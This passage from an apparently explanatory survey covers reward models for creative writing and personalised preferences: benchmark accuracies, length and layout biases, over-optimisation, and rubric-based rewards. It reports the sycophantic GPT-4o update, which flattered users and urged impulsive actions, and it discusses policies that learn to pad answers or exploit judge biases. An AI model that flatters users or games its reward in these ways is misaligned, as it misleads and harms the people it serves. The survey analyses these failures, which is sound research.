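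Xia and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Annotators ranked 16 stories that Llama-3.1-70B wrote for each of about 100 premises, and each reward model then chose one story per premise. In comparisons with other reward models, theirs chose the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time. It therefore chose better than the other models, but these comparisons don't show how close its choices came to the annotators' favourites.

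### Requirements that the prompt states

Reward models do much better when the prompt includes specific requirements for the text. In *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026), each writing task has five stated requirements concerning content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one answer to the full prompt and four more to prompts with one, two, three or four requirements removed. Answers written with more of the requirements in the prompt should meet more of the original five, which gives a correct ranking without anyone rating the answers.

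The researchers compared each model's ranking with this order, using a correlation that is 100 when the two match exactly:

| Who ranked the answers | Correlation | Exact order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.7 | 79.4% |
| Their trained 7B reward model | 94.6 | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 93.6 | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 82.5 | 45.3% |

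The correlation is the percentage of pairs in the right order minus the percentage in the wrong order. A value of 94.6 means the trained model ordered about 97% of pairs correctly, compared with 50 to 60% for most models on WritingPreferenceBench. Training brought a small model close to human raters, but a larger model came nearly as close with only a prompt.

This nearly closes the gap for requirement adherence, which is narrower than quality. A story can have the requested length, tone and ending and still be dull. In many of the pairs on WritingPreferenceBench, both answers do what the task asks, and the rubrics that Chen and colleagues gave their judges barely helped on that benchmark. The same study also tested research reports, where quality depends more on coverage and other things that can be listed in a rubric. There, rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one dataset.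 For the two-day city trip, a reward model could probably learn to detect that a plan omits the requested lunch break. There is much weaker evidence that it could learn to recognise which of two plans with lunch breaks is more enjoyable.

### Length, layout and tone

A reward model can also score well by favoring length. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data, always choosing the longer story would have matched the votes in 65% of pairs. They removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. When they trained a small reward model on a much larger set without this step, it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Using such a model in training rewards a policy for padding its answers.

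Balancing lengths is difficult even for researchers who try to. Ying and colleagues describe their pairs as matched for length, but the lengths of the preferred English answers have a standard deviation of about 1,800, three times that of the rejected ones. If the answers in each pair had similar lengths, the two standard deviations would be similar too. Length may therefore have affected some scores on WritingPreferenceBench, though the standard deviations don't show in which direction.

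Long answers can get high scores from a model judge without addressing the request. Chen and colleagues describe a question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) long. It covered software syntax and general background at length but included only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

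Layout can also bias a judge, as the earlier experiments with added headings and emojis showed. Readers of fiction may dislike added headings, since the scoring guide for WritingPreferenceBench treats a subheading on every paragraph as a sign of formulaic writing. A policy that learned to add headings from a general-purpose judge could write stories that the benchmark's annotators would mark down.

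Reward models may also favour the style of other language models. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the rejected ones were by language models. Their own model did better on these items, but its training data included about 30,000 pairs of a human story and a rewrite by a language model, with the human story always labelled as better. It may therefore have learned to recognise human authorship rather than quality. Testing it on weak human stories and strong model-written ones would help show which it learned.

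There is less evidence on confident tone, because none of these writing tests varies how confident an answer sounds while keeping its content the same. The closest case in Chen and colleagues' study is a detailed answer about the wrong software feature, which Qwen3-Max scored at 8.85 and people at 5.37. A confident tone may have raised the model's score, but so may the answer's length and the model's failure to distinguish the two features. A direct test would rewrite answers of known quality in hesitant and confident versions and measure how much the reward changes.

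### From test accuracy to training

These biases matter more in training than on a fixed test, because the policy can produce more of whatever raises its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect, known as over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against other reward models that imitated it. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

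A simple model shows why accuracy on pairs can give a misleading impression of how much a rising score is worth. Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and let ρ be the correlation between score and quality. The reward model's pairwise accuracy is then

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and when someone selects answers with higher scores, the share of the increase that is real quality is ρ². With an accuracy of 75%, ρ is about 0.71 and half of the increase is real. With an accuracy of 58%, typical of the prompted judges on WritingPreferenceBench, ρ is about 0.25 and only 6% of the increase is real. The rest is error that happened to favour the selected answers.

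Quality still improves in this model, but slowly. It falls when the reward model's errors change during training. The policy moves towards kinds of answers that the reward model wasn't trained on, and learns to produce some that get inflated scores.

### Judges that reason and judges that answer directly

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether the more accurate of two judges also trains the better writer. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 LitBench pairs to act as the reference evaluator. It picks the better story without reasoning first, and its picks matched the Reddit votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories and trained smaller judges to reproduce its labels.

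Two kinds of judge were trained at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One kind answers directly and was trained on labelled examples. The other reasons first and was trained with GRPO, which rewarded it for reaching the right verdict. The judges that reason agreed with the reference evaluator more often at every size. Agreement for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 60.0% before training to 83.2% after.

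The researchers then used each judge to train policies by online DPO, with the policy generating two stories per prompt. The judge compared the two stories in both orders, and the training program discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten training steps, the researchers saved a sample of stories, and the reference evaluator compared samples from different runs. They converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 126 points means winning about 67% of the time.

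The table shows how much higher the best rating was under a direct judge than under a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the direct judge | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
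| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The policy trained with the direct judge was rated higher in seven of the eight settings, and its average lead across all eight was 126 points. In five settings, the interval for the difference excludes zero. The intervals account only for uncertainty in the stored comparisons, so repeating the training could change the results by more than the intervals indicate.

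Policies trained with the reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end, compared with 60 for the other policies. One 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 803 and fell to 501, while a policy whose reasoning judge was untrained had reached 542 by the same step.

Another experiment compared two judges of the same kind, taken from different stages of the same GRPO training. The judge, which reasons, was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that further training improved the judge on human stories while making it less useful for judging the policy's stories.

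Raychev and colleagues offer a possible explanation. GRPO rewarded the judge only for its final verdict, so the judge may have learned reasoning that leads to the right label on familiar stories but doesn't work on new ones. Li and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their judges. When they didn't reward the quality of a judge's critique, 26% of its correct verdicts came with a critique that largely disagreed with the human one. Rewarding the critique reduced this to 17%. Raychev and colleagues didn't measure the quality of their judges' reasoning, so their explanation remains a guess.

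A larger judge helped even when it was already bigger than the policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy got its best results with the 14-billion-parameter direct judge. Weaker regularisation also helped. In online DPO, the coefficient β controls how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best rating from 357 to 1,122. Stronger regularisation can limit over-optimisation, but here it mostly prevented improvement, at least as measured by the reference evaluator.

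### Did the writing get better?

That qualification applies to all these ratings, because no person compared the stories. The reference evaluator and the judges that did best are all Qwen3 models that answer directly. Such models may share biases unrelated to quality when they rate unfamiliar stories, and the reference evaluator would then give higher ratings to the policies those judges trained. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it.

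A different, larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from both kinds of training. It chose the story from training with direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%. This result is compatible with no difference or a modest advantage for either kind of training.

Repetition in the stories is another reason for doubt. In one setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the best-rated stories from training with the direct judge began with the same line. The reference evaluator compares two stories at a time, so it cannot penalise repetition across hundreds of them. It was also trained on the same Reddit votes as the reward model of Fein and colleagues, and readers chose the stories that model rated higher only 56.4% of the time. The evaluator's 79% agreement on human stories may therefore overstate its reliability here as well.

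The experiment also can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method, because the direct judges learned from examples and the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning (GRPO). Separating them would require training direct judges with GRPO or using examples to teach judges to reason. The researchers tried the second approach on one judge, but it reached only 64.7% accuracy, too low for an even comparison.

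The study shows that a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs does not always predict its value in training, even when the same reference evaluator measures both. Raychev and colleagues credit earlier research with the general point. In other work, more accurate scorers did produce better policies. Ren and colleagues trained a policy with each of three scorers, and on two writing benchmarks the policies ranked in the same order as the scorers' test accuracy. On the first benchmark, the policy's score rose from 57.0 to 64.4 with their own reward model, 62.1 with a prompted 7-billion-parameter judge and 61.2 with a Skywork reward model. With only three scorers, the rankings would match by chance one time in six. Li and colleagues also found that the policy trained with the most accurate judge scored highest on all three of their benchmarks.

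The scorers were tested on different kinds of pairs, which may explain part of the difference. Ren and colleagues used model-written answers that met more or fewer stated requirements, and a policy's answers vary in much the same way during training. Raychev and colleagues tested their scorers on stories written by people, then used them to compare stories written by a language model. If this explanation is right, a developer could better predict training results by asking people to choose between the policy's own answers at several points during training and measuring how often the reward model's scores match their choices.

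## How well do reward models follow what a particular user wants?

When several people compare a policy's answers, their choices show what a group prefers, but the traveller with 200 euros needs a plan that suits one person. A reward model could try to score this fit in different ways. It could check the plan against a preference the traveller stated, such as "no early starts", or one inferred from the traveller's history, such as earlier questions about quiet neighbourhoods. It could also predict which plan the traveller will approve of, for example with a thumbs-up.

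Papers tend to use "personalisation" for several tasks that are hard for different reasons. A model mostly has to read carefully to obey a stated preference, but inferring an unstated one takes evidence about the person, which is usually scarce. Evidence of approval is plentiful because many people rate a chatbot's answers, but people can approve of an answer that does them no good.

### Pairs built from a user's own criteria

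The earlier finding that no model scored above 76% on the preferences of particular users comes from *Personalized RewardBench*. Its questions are from LaMP-QA, a dataset that links each question to the asker's earlier posts and to about five criteria for what the asker wanted from an answer. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one told to meet the criteria and one told to avoid them, which produced 2,830 pairs. Five annotators scored every answer, and the researchers regenerated any that the annotators found unsatisfactory.

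The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model picked the answer that met the criteria.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 63.2 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 |

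The often-quoted maximum, 75.94%, is Gemini's score on lifestyle questions alone. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version on every topic, and the mR3 family also got worse between 8 and 14 billion parameters. But the smallest InternLM2 was the weakest of the 17 off-the-shelf models, and the R3 family mostly improved with size.

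These accuracies don't measure how well the models infer preferences, because the models saw nothing about the person asking. The researchers withheld the asker's earlier posts in the main test, reasoning that ordinary reward models have never learned to use them. Without the posts, a model can do better than chance only when the chosen answer is better by ordinary standards or when most people would share the asker's criterion. In one pair, the asker wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. The chosen answer suggests a structured conversation, while the rejected one focuses on technical detail, so someone who knew nothing about the asker could guess which was chosen.

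The researchers acknowledge this overlap but still attribute the models' shortfall to an inability to infer what users want. When they gave Gemini-3-Flash the true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This is good evidence that a capable model can follow stated criteria, at least when the other answer was written to avoid them. The gap of more than 20 points mostly reflects information the models weren't given.

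*Personalized RewardBench* also describes the paired answers as equal in general quality, but its own annotators' scores don't quite support this. On a scale from 1 to 5, chosen answers averaged between 4.89 and 4.99 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, depending on the topic, while rejected answers averaged between 4.30 and 4.72. The gap on personal criteria was far larger, about 4.9 against 1.5, so the pairs do mostly differ in the intended way. But a reward model only has to score the chosen answer slightly higher to be counted as correct, and a difference of about half a point in helpfulness could explain much of the accuracy above 50%. Removing this difference entirely may be impossible, since an answer that avoids everything the user cared about is less helpful to them.

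Gemini's first place is hard to interpret because Gemini also generated the answers. It may detect more easily than other models when its own text avoids a topic. A preference for its own style can't alone explain the result, since it generated both answers in each pair. Testing on pairs from a different model would show whether Gemini still ranks first.

Style also partly predicts the labels. A simple classifier given only how often an answer used each of 150 function words could tell chosen from rejected answers 61 to 65% of the time. It matched GPT-5.1 on arts questions, although the classifier was trained on the benchmark's answers and GPT-5.1 wasn't. When another model paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by about two points at most, so those reward models probably weren't relying on wording.

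### What happens when the model sees the history

In a separate test, the researchers added as many as ten of the person's earlier posts to the prompt. Ordinary reward models were less accurate with these posts than without them. The posts concern other questions, so a reward model has to identify which parts are relevant to the current one.

The researchers then trained a planner model to read the posts and the new question and write down the criteria the person probably had in mind. Reward models that received these criteria regained the lost accuracy and often scored higher than they had without any history. This fits the distinction Pitis and colleagues draw between inferring a context and judging answers within it, because the reward models did better once the planner had inferred the criteria. However, the planner had learned from thousands of LaMP-QA questions with the true criteria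 attached, and few developers have such data about their users.

Training reward models to use a description of the user had mixed results. The researchers tried five methods on three topics. Adding the description raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in only five with a 3-billion-parameter one.

### Does a better score lead to a better policy?

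The researchers say that accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will work for training a policy. They used each of six scalar reward models to train a small Qwen2.5 policy with PPO. A larger Qwen2.5 model then graded each policy's answers against the askers' criteria.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Rank | Policy's grade after PPO | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
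| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Skywork, 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 0.14 | 4 |
| Skywork, 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Skywork, 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 0.09 | 5 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 0.08 | 6 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 0.33 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 22}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.37$$

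For Best-of-N sampling with 16 answers per question, the correlation was 0.26. Ranking the six models at random would give correlations at least this high about a quarter of the time for PPO and a third of the time for Best-of-N. The researchers point out that each accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs per topic. That makes each accuracy precise, but the correlation still rests on only six models. Two older personalised test sets had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14, but six models are too few to show that the new benchmark predicts better.

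Most of the mismatch comes from the smallest InternLM2 model, which barely beat guessing on pairs but trained the second-best policy. The untrained policy's average grade was 0.14, and training with two of the six reward models lowered it. Training also looks unstable, since the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society. The researchers used no KL penalty, so some policies may have drifted into answers that their reward models badly misjudged. Several training runs for each reward model would show how much of the ranking is luck.

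### How a reward model can represent one person

Most users make only a handful of choices, which is too few to train a separate reward model for each person. Developers usually share nearly all of the model between users and learn only a small description of each one.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe a user by a list of numbers, z. A network called an encoder reads a few pairs that the user has labelled and estimates a probability distribution for z. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

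$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A, z) - r(B, z)\big)$$

In this method, known as VPL, the encoder learns to produce values of z that help predict the same person's other choices. A KL penalty keeps the distribution over z close to a fixed prior. Nobody has to decide in advance whether z represents a taste for detail, a level of expertise or something else.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the rewards for two users can have very different scales. This makes it hard to train one policy for both. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the raw reward with the average probability that an answer beats other answers for that user. This amounts to the Borda count again, calculated for one user instead of for many users pooled together.

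The language experiments with VPL used artificial users who followed fixed rules. For instance, one always preferred the answer with the higher helpfulness score, and another preferred the one with the higher honesty score. With those two users and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, VPL was 76% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. With four such users and a much smaller model, the figures were 61% and 53%. VPL needed only about two to eight labelled pairs per user. However, the researchers had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, which left the ordinary model little to learn.

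*PAL* (2024) describes each user as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. If the columns of a matrix P hold K typical preferences, a user's own preference is a = Pw, where the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Lee and colleagues give a closely related form in which each prototype k has its own reward function φ:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x, y)$$

Suppose one function rewards relaxed travel plans and another rewards full ones. A plan with three sights gets 0.9 from the first and 0.3 from the second, while a plan with six sights gets 0.2 and 0.8. For a traveller whose weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the short plan scores 0.78 and the long one 0.32. For someone whose weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the long plan scores 0.62 and the short one 0.48. The system has to learn only the weights for a new user, so a few of that user's choices may be enough. But it can't represent a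 preference that no weighted mix of the functions matches.

A user's preferences can also be described in words. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, have a language model guess which of two answers a user preferred and explain why. They keep the explanations that came with a correct guess, then try different sets of them on other choices by the same person. The language model turns the best set into a short written persona. The method then gives a judge this persona and selected examples of the user's past choices. Unlike a list of numbers, the persona is something the user could read and object to.

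### Results with real people

Testing these methods on real people requires data that records who made each choice, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is one of the main sources. Its 1,500 participants filled in a survey about themselves and then scored chatbots' responses in 8,011 conversations, often on controversial subjects. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the participants came from 75 countries, and each wrote two to five sentences on how an AI system should behave.

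Ryan and colleagues combined 723 PRISM users with 131 users of Chatbot Arena in a test set confusingly named PersonalRewardBench. Half of the PRISM users had 22 pairs or fewer, and half of the Arena users had seven or fewer. The researchers kept only requests that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and only pairs on which five language-model judges often disagreed. These are the accuracies for methods based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, in percent:

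| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with no information about the user | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| Judge with persona and examples | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| One reward model for everyone | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| The same, with persona and examples | 69.7 | 62.7 |

Without any information about the user, an ordinary pooled reward model scored highest, beating VPL and PAL by 6 to 13 points. Giving it a persona and examples made no clear difference. The comparison favours the pooled model because it trained on the full datasets, while the per-user methods could use only people with enough recorded choices. The filter also put the prompted judges at a disadvantage by removing the pairs that were easy for such judges.

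Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a common 0.6-billion-parameter model and found much smaller differences. On PRISM, the pooled reward model was 60.1% accurate, VPL 59.2% and PAL 60.8%. Their own method reached 61.8% and also made the model less overconfident. It represents each user by a distribution that widens when the user has made few choices or the choices conflict. On a dataset of simulated users with very diverse tastes, it was 95.3% accurate, compared with 90.4% for the pooled model, while VPL and PAL fell below the pooled model. Their method therefore gained about five points over the pooled model with simulated users, but less than two with PRISM's real users. Real people agree on more than the simulated users do and are less consistent, and both could contribute to the smaller gain.

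A judge predicts a user's preferences better when it is given more of that user's past choices. Ryan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter judge on Chatbot Arena needed five past choices to beat the same judge without personalisation, and that each further choice added about 0.8 points, up to the 15 they tested. Demographic details such as age and gender were a poor substitute, as they helped the smallest judge on PRISM but slightly lowered the accuracy of the largest.

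For the same 70-billion-parameter judge, a written persona alone lowered accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 53.7%, while past choices alone raised it to 62.0%. When a language model compared PRISM personas with what the participants had said they wanted, it judged that 56% strongly matched their own user, but about 46% also matched a user picked at random. Many personas seem to describe wishes that most people share, such as accuracy or clear structure.

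### Giving the model criteria or a writing sample

If users can say what they want, a reward model doesn't need to infer it. Jia and colleagues' customisable model takes written criteria as input, and it followed them about 97% of the time. In further tests, they replaced some of a user's criteria with ones that favoured the other answer, though most still favoured the original. GPT-4.1's accuracy on unfamiliar topics fell from 89% to 72%, while that of their own 4-billion-parameter model fell only from 97.5% to 93.5%, after training on criteria with similar faults.

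That model reads both answers together and picks one. GRPO needs a separate score for each answer, and the version Jia and colleagues trained to give such scores was only 76 to 78% accurate on the same topics with tidy criteria. They suggest that wishes like "more detailed" make sense mainly as comparisons. A developer could have the better model compare every pair of answers in a group and count each answer's wins, but eight answers would need 28 comparisons.

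The model's rankings change a great deal with the criteria. Jia and colleagues used it to rank 12 chatbots on 522 everyday requests. DeepSeek-R1 came first for users who want detailed analysis and last for users who want concise answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse. An ordinary reward model also ranked DeepSeek-R1 first and Claude last, so following its ranking would have led a user who prefers short answers to the wrong chatbot.

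Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads one sample of a person's writing, reasons about its style and scores how well new texts match. The 7-billion-parameter model picked the matching text about 94% of the time, compared with 65 to 69% for scalar reward models. Giving it two more samples raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. It was still 92% accurate on kinds of writing it hadn't trained on, such as blogs and chat logs. Larger models did better here, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 94% with only a prompt. This test gives the model the evidence it needs to judge a person's preferences, unlike the main test in *Personalized RewardBench*.

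The standard test covers only five authors. For each one, a text counts as preferred if that author wrote it or if it is a lightly reworded version of their writing. The rejected texts include other people's writing and loosely related text from a language model, which can be easy to rule out. Matching someone's style is useful for drafting their emails but may be wrong for answering their questions, because a person who writes long, rambling messages may still want a short reply.

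None of these experiments covers a long conversation. PRISM's conversations average 3.4 turns, and about 85% of the Chatbot Arena pairs in PersonalRewardBench have a single turn. The traveller might rule out early starts in the first message and ask for a revised Sunday plan forty messages later, when the policy has many other details to handle. A test could vary the number of messages between the same preference and the request, and measure how often the answer follows the preference. It should also include travellers who change their minds, to check that the model drops the old preference.

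### When approval became part of the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

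OpenAI describes several changes to the training, including better use of memory and fresher data. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

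Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while the reward from ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, the totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.7(1-w) + 0.5w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.4(1-w) + 0.9w$$

When w is 0.1, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering answer scores 0.45. Once w exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43), the flattering answer scores higher, so GRPO would make it more likely. Neither scorer has changed, and each may be as accurate as before at predicting what it was built to predict.

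The checks before release had some of the same weakness. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem and that some testers found the model slightly "off". OpenAI had not told the testers to look for sycophancy. Users responded well to the update in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live traffic, and OpenAI launched it. A test based on users' immediate reactions is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to please them.

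In its first statement, copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to offer more personalisation features. The statement is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and several things changed at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI would have to repeat the training with and without them to find out.

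Personalisation could make this problem worse. The labels in Chatbot Arena and PRISM also record which answer a person liked at the time, so a per-user reward model that predicts them perfectly has learned what wins that person's approval. Ryan and colleagues warn that such a model may learn to tell users what they most want to hear. The traveller might give a thumbs-up on Thursday to a plan with six exciting sights and be exhausted by Saturday afternoon. A rating after the trip would be better evidence of whether the plan was unhurried, but the developer would have to wait for it, and many travellers would never send one.

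## Which methods have been proposed for scoring such criteria?

A rating given after the trip comes too late to score plans during training. Developers can instead write a rubric in advance that lists what a good plan would contain, and have a judge mark each answer against it. AutoRule, described earlier, applied the same general rules to every answer. Most newer methods use criteria written for each prompt, so the rubric for a city trip can include lunch and the rubric for a medical question can include the right dose.

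### How a rubric becomes a number

A person or a language model writes criteria for a specific prompt and gives each a weight. A judge then marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the highest total possible. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues call a rubric "atomic" when every criterion is a yes-or-no question, and "analytic" when the judge scores each quality separately, for instance on a scale.

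Some criteria describe faults, and these get negative weights. Let $c_j$ be 1 if criterion j is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't. With P for the desirable criteria and N for the faults, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} w_j\,c_j + \sum_{j \in N} |w_j|\,(1 - c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

An answer that avoids a fault therefore has that fault's weight added to its score. Gunjal and colleagues get the same result by wording faults as positive statements, such as "The response avoids misinformation".

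Suppose the rubric for the two-day trip has four criteria, and the policy has written two plans. The second plan repeats the first and adds several paragraphs of local history, which include, somewhere, a reason for visiting each sight.

| Criterion | Weight | Short plan | Padded plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs less than 200 euros | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a reason for visiting each sight | 3 | No | Yes |
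| Leaves an hour for lunch | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Padded with material the traveller doesn't need | −4 | No | Yes |

The short plan scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or about 0.79. The padded plan scores (5 + 3 + 2)/14 = 10/14, or about 0.71. Without the criterion about padding, the short plan would score 7/10 and the padded one 10/10, and GRPO would train the policy to pad.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses another version of the formula, which subtracts the weight of each fault and divides by the positive weights alone, giving 7/10 and 6/10. The choice of version makes no difference in standard GRPO, because for a given rubric one score is always a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant, and GRPO's advantage formula cancels both the multiple and the constant.

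The two plans' scores are only 1/14 apart, so one wrong mark can reverse their order. If the judge overlooks the lunch break in the short plan, that plan drops to 9/14 and loses. To measure how common such mistakes are, Rezaei and colleagues compared several judges' marks on individual criteria with people's marks. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect marking scores 1, the judges averaged 0.81 on everyday requests and 0.77 on expert questions in science and mathematics.

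A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious failure with strengths elsewhere. A plan that breaks the budget but does everything else right scores 9/14. So does a plan that keeps to the budget and isn't padded, but has no lunch break and gives no reasons. A traveller with only 200 euros can't use the first plan. The TripScore reward described earlier avoids this by putting feasibility ahead of everything else.

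### Does a rubric beat a single overall score?

The best-known evidence comes from medicine, and much of it uses HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with roughly ten criteria per conversation and about 48,000 in total. A language model scores responses against these criteria.

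To build their training data, Gunjal and colleagues took about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o turn each answer into a rubric. o3-mini did the same for about 20,000 science questions. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the main baseline, the same judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

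Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, in relative terms, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. That method's judge read the rubric and gave the whole answer one mark from 1 to 10, rather than using the formula above. A version that marked each criterion separately and added up the weights did less well overall. The result is therefore good evidence for telling a judge what to look for, but weaker evidence for adding up separate marks. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the final evaluation, so some of the 31% may come from learning to write answers that this particular model scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but doesn't have this problem.

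Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Only the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without the reference | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
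| A model-written rubric, made from the reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer but no rubric produced about two thirds of the largest gain. This works in medicine because good answers to a clinical question tend to contain the same facts. It suits the two-day trip less well because the judge might mark down a good plan for choosing a different museum from the one in the reference plan. A rubric can require "a museum that matches the traveller's interests" without naming one.

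The weights and pitfalls mattered less than the worked example suggests. The policy scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 37.2% without the pitfalls. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Careless wording may also have contributed. In two of their published rubrics, both pitfalls have a weight of −1, but one describes a fault (failing to mention a risk) and the other describes avoiding a fault. If the judge took them literally, one of the two would count the wrong way whichever sign the training used.

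### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested a similar idea on a much wider range of requests. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, four small models wrote answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100.

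The same large model then scored two of the policy's answers from 0 to 100 on each question. It repeated this 25 times, and the scores were averaged to reduce noise. When a program could settle a question exactly, such as whether a word appears, the researchers averaged the program's result with the large model's score. They kept the 40% of answer pairs whose scores differed most on at least one question, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO.

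The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the better answer in each pair. One used the same large judge without a checklist, and the other used Skywork, a scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Checklist | Judge, no checklist | Skywork |
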